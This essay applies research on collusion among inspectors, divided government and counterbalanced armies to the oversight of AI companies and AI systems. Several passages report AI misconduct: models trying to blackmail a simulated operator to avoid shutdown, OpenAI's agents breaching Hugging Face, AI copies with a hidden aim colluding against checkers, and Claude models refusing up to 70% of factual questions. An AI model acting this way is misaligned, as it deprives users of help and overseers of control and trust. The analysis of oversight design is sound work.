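Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studied how such private arrangements affect supervision. In his example, a factory owner can't tell which of a worker's parts are faulty and hires an engineer to test a sample and report the number of faults. If the owner can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, supervision is easy. The owner pays the engineer a fixed salary regardless of the report, so the engineer has no reason to lie, and pays the worker according to the report.

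But a worker whose pay falls with every reported fault would gladly reward the engineer for overlooking some of them. When the owner can't see that reward, the engineer's reports lose much of their value. In Tirole's most extreme case, the owner has no other information about quality, and the reports become so useless that hiring an engineer wastes money.

Tirole expected most hidden rewards to be favours rather than cash. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a French accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that foremen mostly sided with their workers, so managers struggled to get reliable information from them. Long relationships make such coalitions easier to enforce. Tirole thought this helped explain why organisations hire outside consultants and why governments move civil servants from post to post.

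He also identified a partial remedy, in which the owner ties the engineer's pay to a later, observable result that depends on true quality, such as how many parts customers return. The repeat measurements in Gujarat provided a similar check on pollution auditors. No equivalent exists for a warning about a catastrophe that has never happened, so an AI evaluator who overlooks that kind of danger may never be shown to be wrong.

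### Paying one inspector to expose another

A reward for reporting can break up the deal between the treasurer and the minister. Together they gain 30 by colluding, so however they split it, at least one of them gets at most 15. If voters offer slightly more than 15 to whichever of them exposes the deal, at least one does better by reporting it.

*A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) examines how well this idea works when every available inspector can be bribed. Suppose a contractor is secretly overcharging a government by 60. If a single inspector finds proof, the contractor would pay up to 60 to keep the inspector quiet, so the government would have to offer a reward of 60 for reporting the overcharge and would be no better off.

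With two inspectors working at the same time, the contractor has to bribe both and can afford only 30 each. The government announces that if their reports differ, the inspector who told the truth will receive 35 and the one who lied will suffer a penalty worth 35. Their payoffs, on top of their wages, are these:

| | Inspector B tells the truth | Inspector B lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector A tells the truth** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: +35, B: −5 |
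| **Inspector A lies** | A: −5, B: +35 | A: +30, B: +30 |

Each inspector does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. The paint factories faced the same kind of choice by accident, but here the government created it deliberately. If both inspectors tell the truth, the government recovers the 60 and pays no reward, because it owes one only to an inspector who exposes the other's lie. Competition authorities use a related method when they offer leniency to a cartel member who confesses.

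In general, the reward has to be larger than the bribe, and the penalty at least as large. The reward also has to stay below 60, because above that the contractor could arrange its own exposure and share the reward with an inspector.

These conditions are easy to satisfy, so Kofman and Lawarrée asked why governments don't use the method more often. They mainly blamed the cost of paying two inspectors to do one job. They also noted that the inspectors must be kept from communicating, and that collusion becomes more likely if the same inspectors meet repeatedly. A government with thousands of inspectors can choose two who don't know each other for each case, but this would be hard to do if only two or three organisations could evaluate the most advanced AI models.

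### Why a harsh penalty may deter nobody

To save money, the government could send a second inspector only some of the time, after the first has reported nothing wrong, and threaten liars with a much harsher penalty. Kofman and Lawarrée found that this can fail even with an infinite penalty, although a small chance of a severe punishment can deter as well as a large chance of a mild one.

Suppose the government sends a second inspector half the time and raises the reward to 50. Neither inspector knows who went first. If each expects the other to accept a bribe, any payment above about 17 will buy their silence, and the contractor can afford up to 40. The size of the penalty doesn't matter, because inspectors who think everyone will lie don't expect anyone to be caught.

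The government can solve this by secretly telling some second inspectors that another inspector has already visited. An inspector who is told this knows that the first one took a bribe, and is certain to collect the 50. Neither the first inspector nor the contractor can tell whether the next inspector will know. If the government informs half of the second inspectors, the contractor can afford at most 36 per bribe. With a penalty above 130, an uninformed inspector would demand more than 36, so the bribery stops.

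The method could suit organisations that have to keep outsiders away from their records. Kofman and Lawarrée's example was the American tax authority, which could not by law show tax returns to outside auditors. AI companies have the same difficulty with their training methods. A company could have staff from separate teams check each other, but its managers would then offer the rewards, and they may be the people who most need checking.

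The model also assumes that inspectors find perfect proof and can't frame an honest contractor. Two evaluators of an AI model may honestly disagree, and if either risked a penalty for disagreeing, each would have reason to report what they expected the other to report. Rewarding rivals for exposing each other works best for wrongdoing that leaves clear evidence, such as falsifying a test result or skipping a safety test.

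Deterring collusion costs more when some overseers are honest and nobody knows which. Kofman and Lawarrée's *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996) considers an employer who relies on one auditor. To stop dishonest auditors from taking bribes, the employer has to reward every auditor who refuses, including those who would have refused anyway. Tolerating some collusion can then be cheaper, although it weakens the deterrent.

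### Giving each overseer less to sell

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, argued that a government can split a job between regulators instead of having two regulators do the same job. Each regulator then has only some of the tasks and some of the means of monitoring, and so has less discretion to misuse. Kofman and Lawarrée described an earlier version of the argument in terms of increasing returns, meaning that information from one source is worth more to a corrupt regulator who already has information from another.

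Suppose one regulator sees a company's accounts and another sees its accident reports. Either might sell the company a favour, but neither knows enough to hide everything or to work out how much the company would pay for that. Laffont and Martimort proved that competition between regulators improves matters when each proposes a deal that the company would accept whatever its hidden characteristics, such as its true costs. The benefit depends on the kind of deal the regulators can make.

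Splitting information also makes honest oversight harder. METR, for example, could not have judged Anthropic's speed-up from benchmark scores alone. If a danger is visible only when all the information is combined, someone has to see all of it, and anyone who wants to hide the danger has more to gain from keeping that person quiet.

### Checks that make politicians cheaper to bribe

In all these models, it counts as a success when officials can take less. Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013) showed in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* that this can backfire if a third party has money to spend. In their model, a poor majority elects a president to tax the rich and share out the proceeds. Checks and balances stop the president from taking much for personal gain, but a president with little to gain from office is cheaper for a well-organised elite to bribe.

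If officials' satisfaction from money grows with its square root, each extra unit matters less than the one before. For an official who has nothing, a bribe of 9 raises satisfaction by 3. An official who already takes 100 would need a bribe of 69 to gain as much, because the square root of 100 is 10 and the square root of 169 is 13.

Voters may therefore prefer a president who steals from them but still taxes the rich. Acemoglu and colleagues expect checks to be less likely where the elite is better organised and where inequality is high. Their case studies of Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela fit the model, which makes the mechanism believable but doesn't show how common it is.

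The result matters for the fourth condition, that a check has to last. The people a check was meant to protect can vote it away, and they may have good reasons. The result also suggests that overseers need secure funding and status of their own. An evaluator who is always short of money is cheaper to influence than one who isn't, even if both start out equally honest.

### Rivals who expect to lose power

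In the models so far, voters, owners and governments can reward or punish the officials below them. Courts often have no higher authority that can make a government obey their rulings, yet many governments accept rulings they dislike. Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, attributes this to competition between political parties that take turns in power. A party that ignores the courts today will have no protection from them when its opponents take over.

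He found that parties keep supporting independent courts only if each party faces a real chance of losing power, the judges are moderate, and the parties care about the future and dislike risk.

Another invented example shows what each requirement adds. Without independent courts, the ruling party gets 10 per term and the opposition gets 0. With them, the ruling party gets 6 and the opposition gets 4. A party that wins half of all elections averages 5 either way, so it would have no reason to want the courts if it cared only about averages. But if its satisfaction is again the square root of what it gets, a loss from a low level hurts more than an equal gain from a high level helps. A term is then worth 2.22 on average with courts and 1.58 without.

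The party in power today still loses 0.71 in the current term by obeying the courts, but it gains an average of 0.64 in each later term. It will therefore defy the courts if it looks only one term ahead and obey them if it looks two terms ahead.

A party that expects to win more than about 74% of elections is better off without courts, no matter how far into the future it plans. Immoderate judges would lose support too. If their rulings left each party with only 2 per term, whether or not it was in power, a term with courts would be worth 1.41, and both parties would prefer to have no courts.

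Stephenson also ran what he called a preliminary empirical test, and the results supported his main predictions. Repeated dealings do much more good in his argument, where patience helps political opponents respect each other's rights, than in Kofman and Lawarrée's model, where it helps corrupt inspectors protect each other. In both cases the rivals look after themselves. Outsiders benefit from the parties' restraint only if the rules that protect an opposition politician also protect everyone else.

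Rivals can therefore restrain each other without an authority above them if each expects to be the weaker one some day. But the parties Stephenson describes lose power because voters remove them, so even this case depends on the public. Where rivals don't face elections, markets or military strength would have to remove them from power instead.

### Which conditions AI rivals meet

In all of these models except Stephenson's, dividing power disciplines those who hold it only if the rivals' interests conflict over the wrongdoing itself, someone outside the deal can reward or punish them, and secret agreements are hard to keep. In Stephenson's model, the parties must expect to change places. Unlike the two rulers who raid the pool, the treasurer and minister must agree before either can do harm.

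| Condition | AI companies | States | AI systems run by one developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their interests conflict over the wrongdoing | Sometimes, but all may gain from lax rules | Often, though both may want to hide the same practices | Only if training produces such a conflict |
| Neither can do the harm alone | No | No | Yes, if the developer requires several approvals |
| An outsider can reward or punish them | Partly, through courts and regulators | Not in the case of great powers | Yes, the developer |
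| Secret deals are hard to keep | Doubtful, since a few companies meet repeatedly | Varies with trust and intelligence | Only if the developer can isolate them |
| Each expects to be the weaker one at times | Yes, while the lead changes hands | Less clearly | Not in the same sense, since developers replace old models |

AI companies are more like the two rulers than the treasurer and the minister, because none needs another's consent to release a system. A company that takes a risk with the public's safety keeps the profit and bears only part of the damage. Adding more such companies could increase the danger, as adding rulers did.

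A law could require another body's consent before a release, but a competitor would be a poor choice. The treasurer wants to keep the total down and has no reason to stop the government from working, whereas a rival company would gain by blocking every product, safe or unsafe. An outside overseer fits the role better, and rivals could still give it evidence in return for a reward.

A government and an AI company are closer to needing each other's consent when the government controls permits and contracts and the company controls technology the government wants. They can also exchange favours that are hard to see, as when the government offers favourable rules and the company offers special access. They don't expect to change places, so the company's leaders can't restrain the government by reminding it that they may govern next.

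States have no authority above them to pay for reports or punish lies. Limits between them would have to depend on Stephenson's reasoning, which implies that a country will accept limits more readily if it thinks it could fall behind. If American policy aims to keep China permanently behind in AI and succeeds, the United States would lose one of its reasons to accept limits.

A developer has the most freedom to build these conditions into a group of AI systems. It can require several of them to approve an action, restrict their communication as Drexler suggests, and secretly tell some checkers that an earlier one has approved the work. It can also plant faults to see which checkers report them. But restricting communication may fail, as it did with OpenAI's agents.

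In these models, the contractor has to bribe the inspector because the two want different things. Two copies of an AI model with the same hidden aim could collude without payment, since each already wants the other to succeed. To get one copy to report the other, the developer would have to offer a reward that the copy values more than that aim, and it may be that nobody knows what the aim is.

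## What divided governments and divided armies show

Madison expected officials to resist encroachment because their ambitions depended on the rights of their offices. The record of two centuries of American government, and of rulers who divided their armed forces, shows how often such resistance occurs.

### Party before office

Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, two American law professors, argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that officials usually follow their party instead of their institution. Madison and his colleagues did not anticipate national parties. Once parties formed, a senator's chances of re-election depended partly on the popularity of the party's president, so senators who exposed that president's misconduct would hurt their own chances. Levinson and Pildes concluded that Congress and the president compete mainly when different parties control the two branches.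 The competition can almost disappear when one party controls both. One party has controlled both more often than not since 1832, according to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*.

The treasurer and the minister in the earlier example checked each other because voters could dismiss one and keep the other. If the two ran for office together, the treasurer would also lose votes over any theft by the minister, and so would have a reason to hide it.

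In *Empire-Building Government in Constitutional Law* (2005), Levinson had already questioned a deeper part of Madison's theory, the assumption that branches of government seek power for themselves. The owner of a growing business keeps the extra profit, but a member of Congress gains little when Congress becomes more powerful, because voters care about policies and benefits for their district. Defending Congress is also a collective action problem, since a member who fights the president suffers the political damage alone and shares any benefit with 534 others.

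Congress has given away a great deal of power. *Can Enhanced Oversight Repair "The Broken Branch"?* (Kriner, 2009) describes how, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress voted almost unanimously to let the president use force against whichever nations, organisations or people he judged responsible. The Bush administration later cited that vote to justify tapping Americans' international communications without a warrant.

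### Counting investigations

If Levinson and Pildes are right, Congress should investigate the president's administration more when the president's opponents control at least one house (divided government) than when one party controls the presidency and both houses (unified government). Investigations are a good test because Congress can start them without the president's consent. Committees cannot order an administration to change course, but Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler, writing for LSE (2014), estimated that 20 more days of hearings into misconduct lower a president's approval by about 2.5%, similar to the effect of a large fall in consumer confidence.

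The political scientist David Mayhew ran the first systematic test in *Divided We Govern* (1991). He looked for investigations between 1946 and 1990 in which a committee accused the executive branch of misbehaviour and the story made the front page of the *New York Times* on at least 20 days. He found 31, spread roughly evenly between unified and divided government. Mayhew thought members of Congress sought publicity whichever party governed, and American parties were too loosely organised to stop them.

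In a *Book Review* of Mayhew's work, Steven Smith (1992) objected that the most sensational scandals may be the ones Congress finds hardest to ignore, even when its own party is in trouble. This could hide a real difference between friendly and hostile Congresses. Suppose every Congress faces one enormous scandal and ten moderate ones. Both kinds of Congress investigate the enormous scandal, but a friendly one investigates only two of the moderate scandals, while a hostile one investigates eight. Counting only front-page scandals would give one investigation for each Congress, while counting all scandals would give three for the friendly Congress and nine for the hostile one.

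Later researchers counted more investigations and measured their intensity. *Divided We Quarrel* (2009), by David Parker and Matthew Dull, covered 1947 to 2004. It recorded how often committees investigated, how many days the hearings lasted and how many pages of proceedings Congress published, according to LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond* (2014). Under divided government, the House investigated more often and at greater length. The Senate did not, perhaps because its rules give the minority party more influence.

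In *Divided Government and Congressional Investigations* (2008), Kriner and Liam Schwartz updated Mayhew's analysis and also measured the scope and intensity of investigations. They too found far more investigation under divided government, especially when the majority party in Congress was united. Under unified government, a united majority investigated less than a divided one.

Mayhew's choice of years also matters. Kriner and Schickler later identified every congressional investigation of the executive branch from 1898 to 2014, nearly 12,000 days of hearings in all. They reported in Good Authority, a political science publication, that Congress was consistently more willing to investigate under divided government than under unified government, but that the gap was widest when the parties were far apart. From 1937 to 1980 the parties overlapped, with conservative southern Democrats often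 siding with Republicans. Some committee chairmen investigated or challenged presidents of their own party. Martin Dies and Howard Smith investigated Franklin Roosevelt's agencies, and J. William Fulbright challenged Lyndon Johnson over Vietnam.

Most of the years Mayhew studied fall in that period. His finding that party control made little difference may therefore be roughly right for the biggest scandals of his time but a poor guide to Congress since. The exception also supports the idea behind the party theory, because Democrats investigated other Democrats when they disagreed about policy, so their actual interests mattered more than their party label.

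### The Iraq War hearings

Kriner's essay compares congressional oversight of the Iraq War before and after Democrats took over Congress in January 2007. Republicans held both the presidency and Congress when the United States invaded in March 2003. Kriner counted the days of hearings that criticised how the administration was running the war. He found about 50 in almost four years of Republican control of Congress and 65 in the first fifteen months of Democratic control, so the monthly rate rose roughly fourfold.

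Some of that increase had other causes. Congress holds more hearings in months when it sits for longer, and after allowing for this, Kriner's estimates imply that divided government multiplied the rate by about 2.9, or by about 2 after also allowing for American casualties and major events in the war. There was only one change of control, and Democrats won largely because of anger about the war, so public opinion may have driven both the election result and the hearings.

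But Kriner notes that most of the abuses Democrats investigated in early 2007 were known before the election, so Congress had not simply been waiting for information. Wounded soldiers, for example, had been living in poor conditions at Walter Reed, an army hospital, for some time. One of the few hearings to mention the hospital while Republicans controlled Congress praised the military's efforts to help soldiers return to civilian life.

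Before 2007, Democrats had plenty of motive to investigate but did not chair the committees. They still held some informal hearings, which account for almost a tenth of the critical hearing days under Republican control. The parties' interests were therefore divided throughout the war, but that division produced much more oversight once the president's opponents also held the formal powers of Congress.

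Levinson and Pildes suggested giving the opposition party such powers even when it is in the minority. Germany's constitution already does this by letting a quarter of the members of parliament force the creation of a committee of inquiry.

### Voters as the source of the motive

A change in how Americans choose senators makes it possible to test where the motive to investigate comes from. State legislatures chose senators until 1913, when the Seventeenth Amendment gave the choice to voters. Voters had always elected the House directly, so it serves as a comparison. If something else about the period, such as the growth of federal agencies, had encouraged investigations, the House should have investigated more too.

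Lowande and Peck (2015), in *Congressional Investigations and the Electoral Connection*, compiled investigations of alleged wrongdoing and gross inefficiency from 1791 to 1926. After the Seventeenth Amendment introduced the direct election of senators, the Senate became much more likely to investigate when the president belonged to the other party. The published version reports little change in the House.

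Parties had opposed each other in the Senate long before the Seventeenth Amendment required direct elections in 1913, but party rivalry alone had produced less scrutiny. Senators investigated more once they answered to voters who could reward them for it. This fits Madison's view that voters were the main control on government.

### What party rivalry leaves unchecked

Parker has warned that more investigations do not necessarily mean better government. In Big Sky Politics' *divided government matters* (2010), he wrote that committees under divided government may investigate for partisan advantage but ignore the deals that members of both parties use to win benefits for their districts. He blamed this for lax oversight of the Minerals Management Service, which supervised offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. *Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse* (Parker and Dull, 2013)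 found the same pattern across House committees. The most partisan committees responded most strongly to divided government, while committees that mainly distributed benefits investigated less.

Rivals can also choose targets that suit them. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) found that oversight also surges at the start of unified government, because the new majority examines decisions made under the previous president. This may still uncover wrongdoing, but only after the people responsible have left office.

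Congressional committees need enough staff to act on their motives to investigate. Brookings' *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era* reports that the effect of divided government disappears when committees have few staff. Paul Light, a scholar of public administration, studied the 100 most significant investigations of executive-branch failures between 1945 and 2012. His 2016 Brookings paper concluded that other factors predict an investigation's quality and impact better than divided government does.

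Party rivalry is better at exposing a president than at removing one, because heavier penalties require more agreement. A House majority can hold hearings or impeach a president, but removal takes two thirds of the Senate, which almost always means votes from the president's own party. In 2021, 57 of 100 senators, including seven Republicans, voted to convict Donald Trump, ten fewer than needed.

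New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* claims more than the evidence supports. It notes that the Watergate inquiry, the 1975 investigation of domestic spying and the Iran-Contra hearings all took place when Democrats controlled Congress and a Republican was president, and asserts that none would have happened under unified government. But Republicans held both the presidency and Congress in the 1920s when the Senate exposed the Teapot Dome scandal, in which an interior secretary leased government oil reserves without competitive bidding. A Democratic senator, Thomas Walsh, led the inquiry with the help of Republicans who disliked their party's leadership.

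Elinson (2023), in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, argues that scholars have neglected divisions within parties. In a draft of the article, Elinson also writes that divided government has not led to any sustained defence of Congress's powers. An opposition party that expects to win the next presidential election has little reason to weaken the presidency permanently, even if it often attacks the current president.

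### Constitutions on paper and in practice

American evidence cannot settle whether formal checks matter, because the basic structure of the US constitution has stayed much the same. Constitutions vary more across other countries. In an abstract posted on Election Law Blog, Stephen Gardbaum extends the party theory to every form of government. He adds that voting rules also matter, because they affect how many parties there are and whether one party can win control of the whole government.

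The case for formal checks relies on comparisons across many countries. Rafael La Porta and colleagues examined the constitutional rules of 71 countries in *Judicial Checks and Balances* (2004). Countries that gave judges secure positions and let courts review laws tended to have more economic and political freedom. If party loyalty made such rules meaningless, the rules and these freedoms should be unrelated.

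But the causation may run the other way, because governments that already respect freedom are more willing to accept independent judges. Freedom and judicial independence could also share a third cause. Parties that expect to alternate in power, as in Stephenson's theory of why governments obey courts, have reason both to protect judges and to treat their opponents decently.

In *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004), Edward Glaeser and colleagues identified a further flaw in measures of how tightly a country constrains its leader. Researchers often score these constraints partly by how leaders behave, so a dictator who chooses restraint can receive the same score as a president forced into it by a court, even though the dictator could change course at any time.

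Lars Feld and Stefan Voigt's 2003 study of judicial independence and economic growth compared independence in law with independence in practice across 57 countries. Independence that existed only in law had no effect on growth, while countries whose judges were independent in practice grew faster. The second result has the same problem of cause and effect, because a growing economy may make it easier to leave judges alone. The contrast still shows that a constitutional promise of independence is a poor guide to how judges will be treated.

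Some written rules appear to help. James Melton and Tom Ginsburg, in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* (2014), found that among legal protections, only the rules for selecting and removing judges made them more independent in practice, and that these rules worked best in combination.

A party with a large enough majority can rewrite even those rules. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party and its ally won about 53% of the vote in 2010 but two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution. They gave themselves the power to nominate constitutional court judges without the opposition's agreement, and enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. They also lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which forced out many senior ones. The courts, parliament and government remained separate bodies, but one party increasingly chose who ran them.

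Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman found similar sequences in the 16 countries they studied in *Backsliding* (2021), including Hungary, Turkey and Venezuela. Hostility between parties helps a leader who wants fewer limits on executive power win office. The leader then gains a legislative majority that goes along with attacks on courts, election authorities and the press. Each attack is small enough that opponents struggle to agree on when to resist. Because Haggard and Kaufman chose countries where democracy had declined, their study cannot show how often a dominant party leaves checks on its power in place. But it does show why a legislature may help dismantle limits on the executive that also protect the legislature.

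### Rulers who divide their armies

Some rulers use rivalry to protect themselves. A president who fears a military coup can create a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia outside the army's command. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. A guard whose pay and status depend on the president would probably lose both if the army took over, so it has a strong motive to fight for him.

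In *Preventing Coups d'État* (2018), the political scientist Erica De Bruin used data on the security forces of 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed where rulers had counterbalanced the army with other armed forces. But counterbalancing did not make attempts less common overall, and creating a new force raised the risk of an attempt in the following year. Officers may see the new force as a threat to their budget and status and act before it grows strong.

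Invented figures show how the same measure can be dangerous at first and useful later:

| Situation | Chance of a coup attempt in a year | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of losing power to a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counterbalancing | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| First year of a new guard | 10% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Established guard | 4% | 25% | 1% |

Part of the danger in the first year may come from whatever led the ruler to create the force. A president who hears rumours of a plot is more likely to recruit a guard, and the plotters might have acted anyway, so new guards could look more provocative than they are. These prior threats cannot easily explain why coups fail more often against rulers with rival forces, because those rulers should, if anything, be in the weakest position.

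In Ghana, President Kwame Nkrumah built up a guard regiment outside the army's command, and army officers resented its better equipment and treatment. They overthrew him in February 1966 while he was abroad. The guard fought back at his official residence, as he had intended, but it was too weak to hold out and surrendered within the day.

De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) describes a further danger. When another part of the state takes up arms against a coup, neither side may be able to win quickly, and the fighting can grow into a civil war.

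Sudan shows how badly the method can go wrong. Omar al-Bashir, who ruled the country for thirty years, created the Rapid Support Forces in 2013 out of militias that had fought for him in Darfur, and came to rely on them for protection against his own army. In 2019, after months of protests, the army and the Rapid Support Forces joined to remove him. In 2021 they joined again to overthrow the civilian-led government that was supposed to prepare the country for elections. In April 2023 they went to war with each other, and the fighting drove millions from their homes.

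The army and the Rapid Support Forces had different commanders, sources of money and ambitions throughout. They still cooperated against Bashir and then against the civilians, as the two AI systems did in the earlier coin-toss example. When they began fighting each other, no court or parliament had the power to settle the dispute.

Even successful counterbalancing protects the ruler, elected or not. A guard that saves an elected president from a coup can also help a dictator crush protests. De Bruin's evidence therefore shows that rival forces can help a ruler stay in power, but gives no reason to expect them to hold that ruler accountable.

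### Which condition failed

| Case | Condition that failed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Congress under a united governing party | Motive | Exposing the president would hurt the majority's own party |
| The opposition before it wins control of Congress | Power | It cannot chair committees or compel witnesses |
| Spending that benefits both parties | Motive | Neither party gains by ending it |
| Hungary's courts after 2010 | Lasting over time | The governing party changed who chose the judges |
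| Ghana's presidential guard | Power | The army overpowered it |
| Sudan's rival forces | Motive, then lasting over time | They gained by cooperating, then fought for control |

Undetected wrongdoing was rarely the problem in these cases. Many people knew about the conditions at Walter Reed, and Hungary's parliament changed the courts in public. Better information would not have helped much when those with the power to act preferred not to.

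A real division of interests matters more than formal separation in giving actors a motive to check each other. Separate offices do little when the same party fills them, and members of one party will check each other if they disagree strongly enough. But formal powers and rules also matter. Democrats needed committee chairmanships to investigate the Iraq War properly, and rules on appointing judges can protect courts until some party becomes strong enough to change them. Sudan's two forces had divided interests but hardly any enforceable rules, so they could settle their rivalry only by violence.

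An AI company might give its safety team, board and product managers separate powers over the release of a new model. But if they all own shares whose value depends on releasing it soon, they may have little reason to check one another, much like a president and a Congress from the same party.

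## Whether rival companies expose each other or collude

When everyone inside a company gains from an early release, its competitors may seem better watchdogs, because they lose customers to a rival that cuts corners. Evidence from other industries shows how often companies expose each other and what makes them do it.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who had exposed each one. Competitors played only a small part. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, the media 13%, regulators from outside the financial markets 13%, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial fraud, 7%.

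One fraud from that period shows why. WorldCom, a telephone company, hid billions of dollars of costs, which made it look far more efficient than it was. AT&T and Sprint lost investors' confidence because they could not match WorldCom's profit margins, so they had a strong reason to expose it. They could tell that its figures were hard to explain but had no access to its ledgers. WorldCom's own internal auditors found the fraud in 2002.

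Employees can see their company's accounts but often suffer for speaking up. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower reported losing their job, leaving under pressure or having their duties changed. Money seems to encourage employees to come forward. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep part of what it recovers, and such fraud is common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in industries where they could not expect such a reward.

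The study covers only frauds that came to light, and it may undercount the role of competitors. If a company quietly tips off a journalist or an agency, as some competitors of American polluters do, someone else gets the credit. Even so, rivals without inside information seem to be bad at detecting this kind of wrongdoing.

### The carmakers who agreed not to be too clean

Rivals who meet regularly know much more about each other, but they may use that knowledge to collude rather than to expose each other. BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings on cleaning diesel exhaust. A diesel car can remove harmful nitrogen oxides by injecting a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better, but the car then needs a larger tank or more frequent refills.

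The European Commission found that between 2009 and 2014 the companies agreed on the sizes of their AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also shared estimates of how much fluid their cars would use. This assured each company that the others would not clean their exhaust better than the law required, although all of them had the technology to do so.

In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million, but it paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development. The companies were not accused of fixing prices or dividing markets. The Commission also did not find that they had coordinated their use of software to cheat emissions tests, which was a separate scandal.

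The Commission also told the companies that they could standardise the opening through which drivers pour in the fluid, discuss the fluid's quality, and jointly develop a software platform for dosing it. The same engineers could therefore lawfully cooperate to make the technology work, but could not agree to limit its use.

### Rewarding the first to confess

Daimler had the evidence that WorldCom's rivals lacked because it took part in the cartel as well as competing with the other members. A leniency programme gives cartel members a motive to confess, because the first to do so escapes punishment.

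Suppose each member of a cartel expects to gain 20 by keeping it going. The authorities have a 10% chance of uncovering it without a confession, in which case they fine each member 100, so staying silent is worth 20 − 10 = 10. The first member to confess gives up the gain but pays no fine, so confessing is worth 0. Every member therefore stays silent if none of them fears that another will confess.

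Now suppose a member thinks another will confess first with probability *q*. Silence is then worth 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, which is negative once *q* exceeds about 9%. A small suspicion therefore makes confession the better choice, and each member knows the others are making the same calculation.

Nathan Miller tested whether leniency works in practice in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), using about twenty years of American cartel cases. In August 1993, midway through that period, the US Department of Justice began guaranteeing leniency to the first cartel member to confess before an investigation had started.

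Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so Miller relied on timing. If the new leniency policy made existing cartels easier to catch, discoveries should have jumped at first. If it also discouraged companies from forming new ones, discoveries should later have dropped below their old level, with fewer cartels left to find. Discoveries followed that pattern. Miller estimated that leniency raised the detection rate by 62% and cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59%. The exact figures depend on his model, and evidence from a single policy change can't rule out other causes.

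Leniency is only valuable to a company that faces punishment. An AI company could reveal that it and its competitors had all skipped a safety test, but if no law required the test, the company would have no fine to escape and would get little from confessing except bad publicity.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's models. They published the results that August as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They used the same programming interface as customers, but each company relaxed some of its external safeguards to keep them from interfering with the tests.

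Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and judged one of them, o3, to be at least as well behaved overall as its own. But it found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with simulated requests about making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but easier than o3 to trick with some prompts designed to get around safeguards. In one set of factual tests, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models refused less often but made more mistakes.

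Each company published unflattering facts about a competitor. Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including its own, would sometimes try to blackmail a simulated human operator to avoid being shut down.

The exercise met the first of the four conditions for a check by a rival, because each company had the expertise to find faults in the other's models. But the models were already on sale, so the tests could not delay their release. Neither company examined how the other trained its models or protected them from theft. Tests that Anthropic developed on Claude might also work poorly on other models.

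Each company also needed the other's permission to test its models. Shortly before they published the results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking terms that forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing. But a company can also cut off a competitor over an embarrassing result, and the competitor would have no right to regain access.

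### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Some companies' safety policies depend partly on what their rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer.

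Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026. According to Time magazine, it dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Under the revised policy, it promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it believed both that it was the leader and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

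A clause like OpenAI's could in theory make everyone more careful. In the five-team race described earlier, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its expected payoff by 0.003 because it becomes more likely to win. If the other four immediately match the cut, its chance of winning stays at one in five, and the added danger lowers its expected payoff by 0.002. A team that expects to be matched therefore has no reason to cut. Similarly, a shop's promise to match any competitor's price can discourage competitors from offering discounts.

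But the threat deters only if rivals can see each other's safeguards and believe that others will match any relaxation. If one company relaxes its safeguards anyway, the clauses allow the others to follow, which would leave the public facing several careless developers instead of one. A company under pressure to release a model could also persuade itself that a competitor had moved first. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment helps because outsiders could question its reasons, but OpenAI itself decides whether its conditions have been met.

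### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached computer systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such a break-in leaves evidence on the victim's computers and in the attacker's records. Competitors ordinarily see neither, so they are poorly placed to raise the alarm unless the agents attack them too. Detection depends on the victim and the company running the agents, and that company has an obvious reason to keep quiet.

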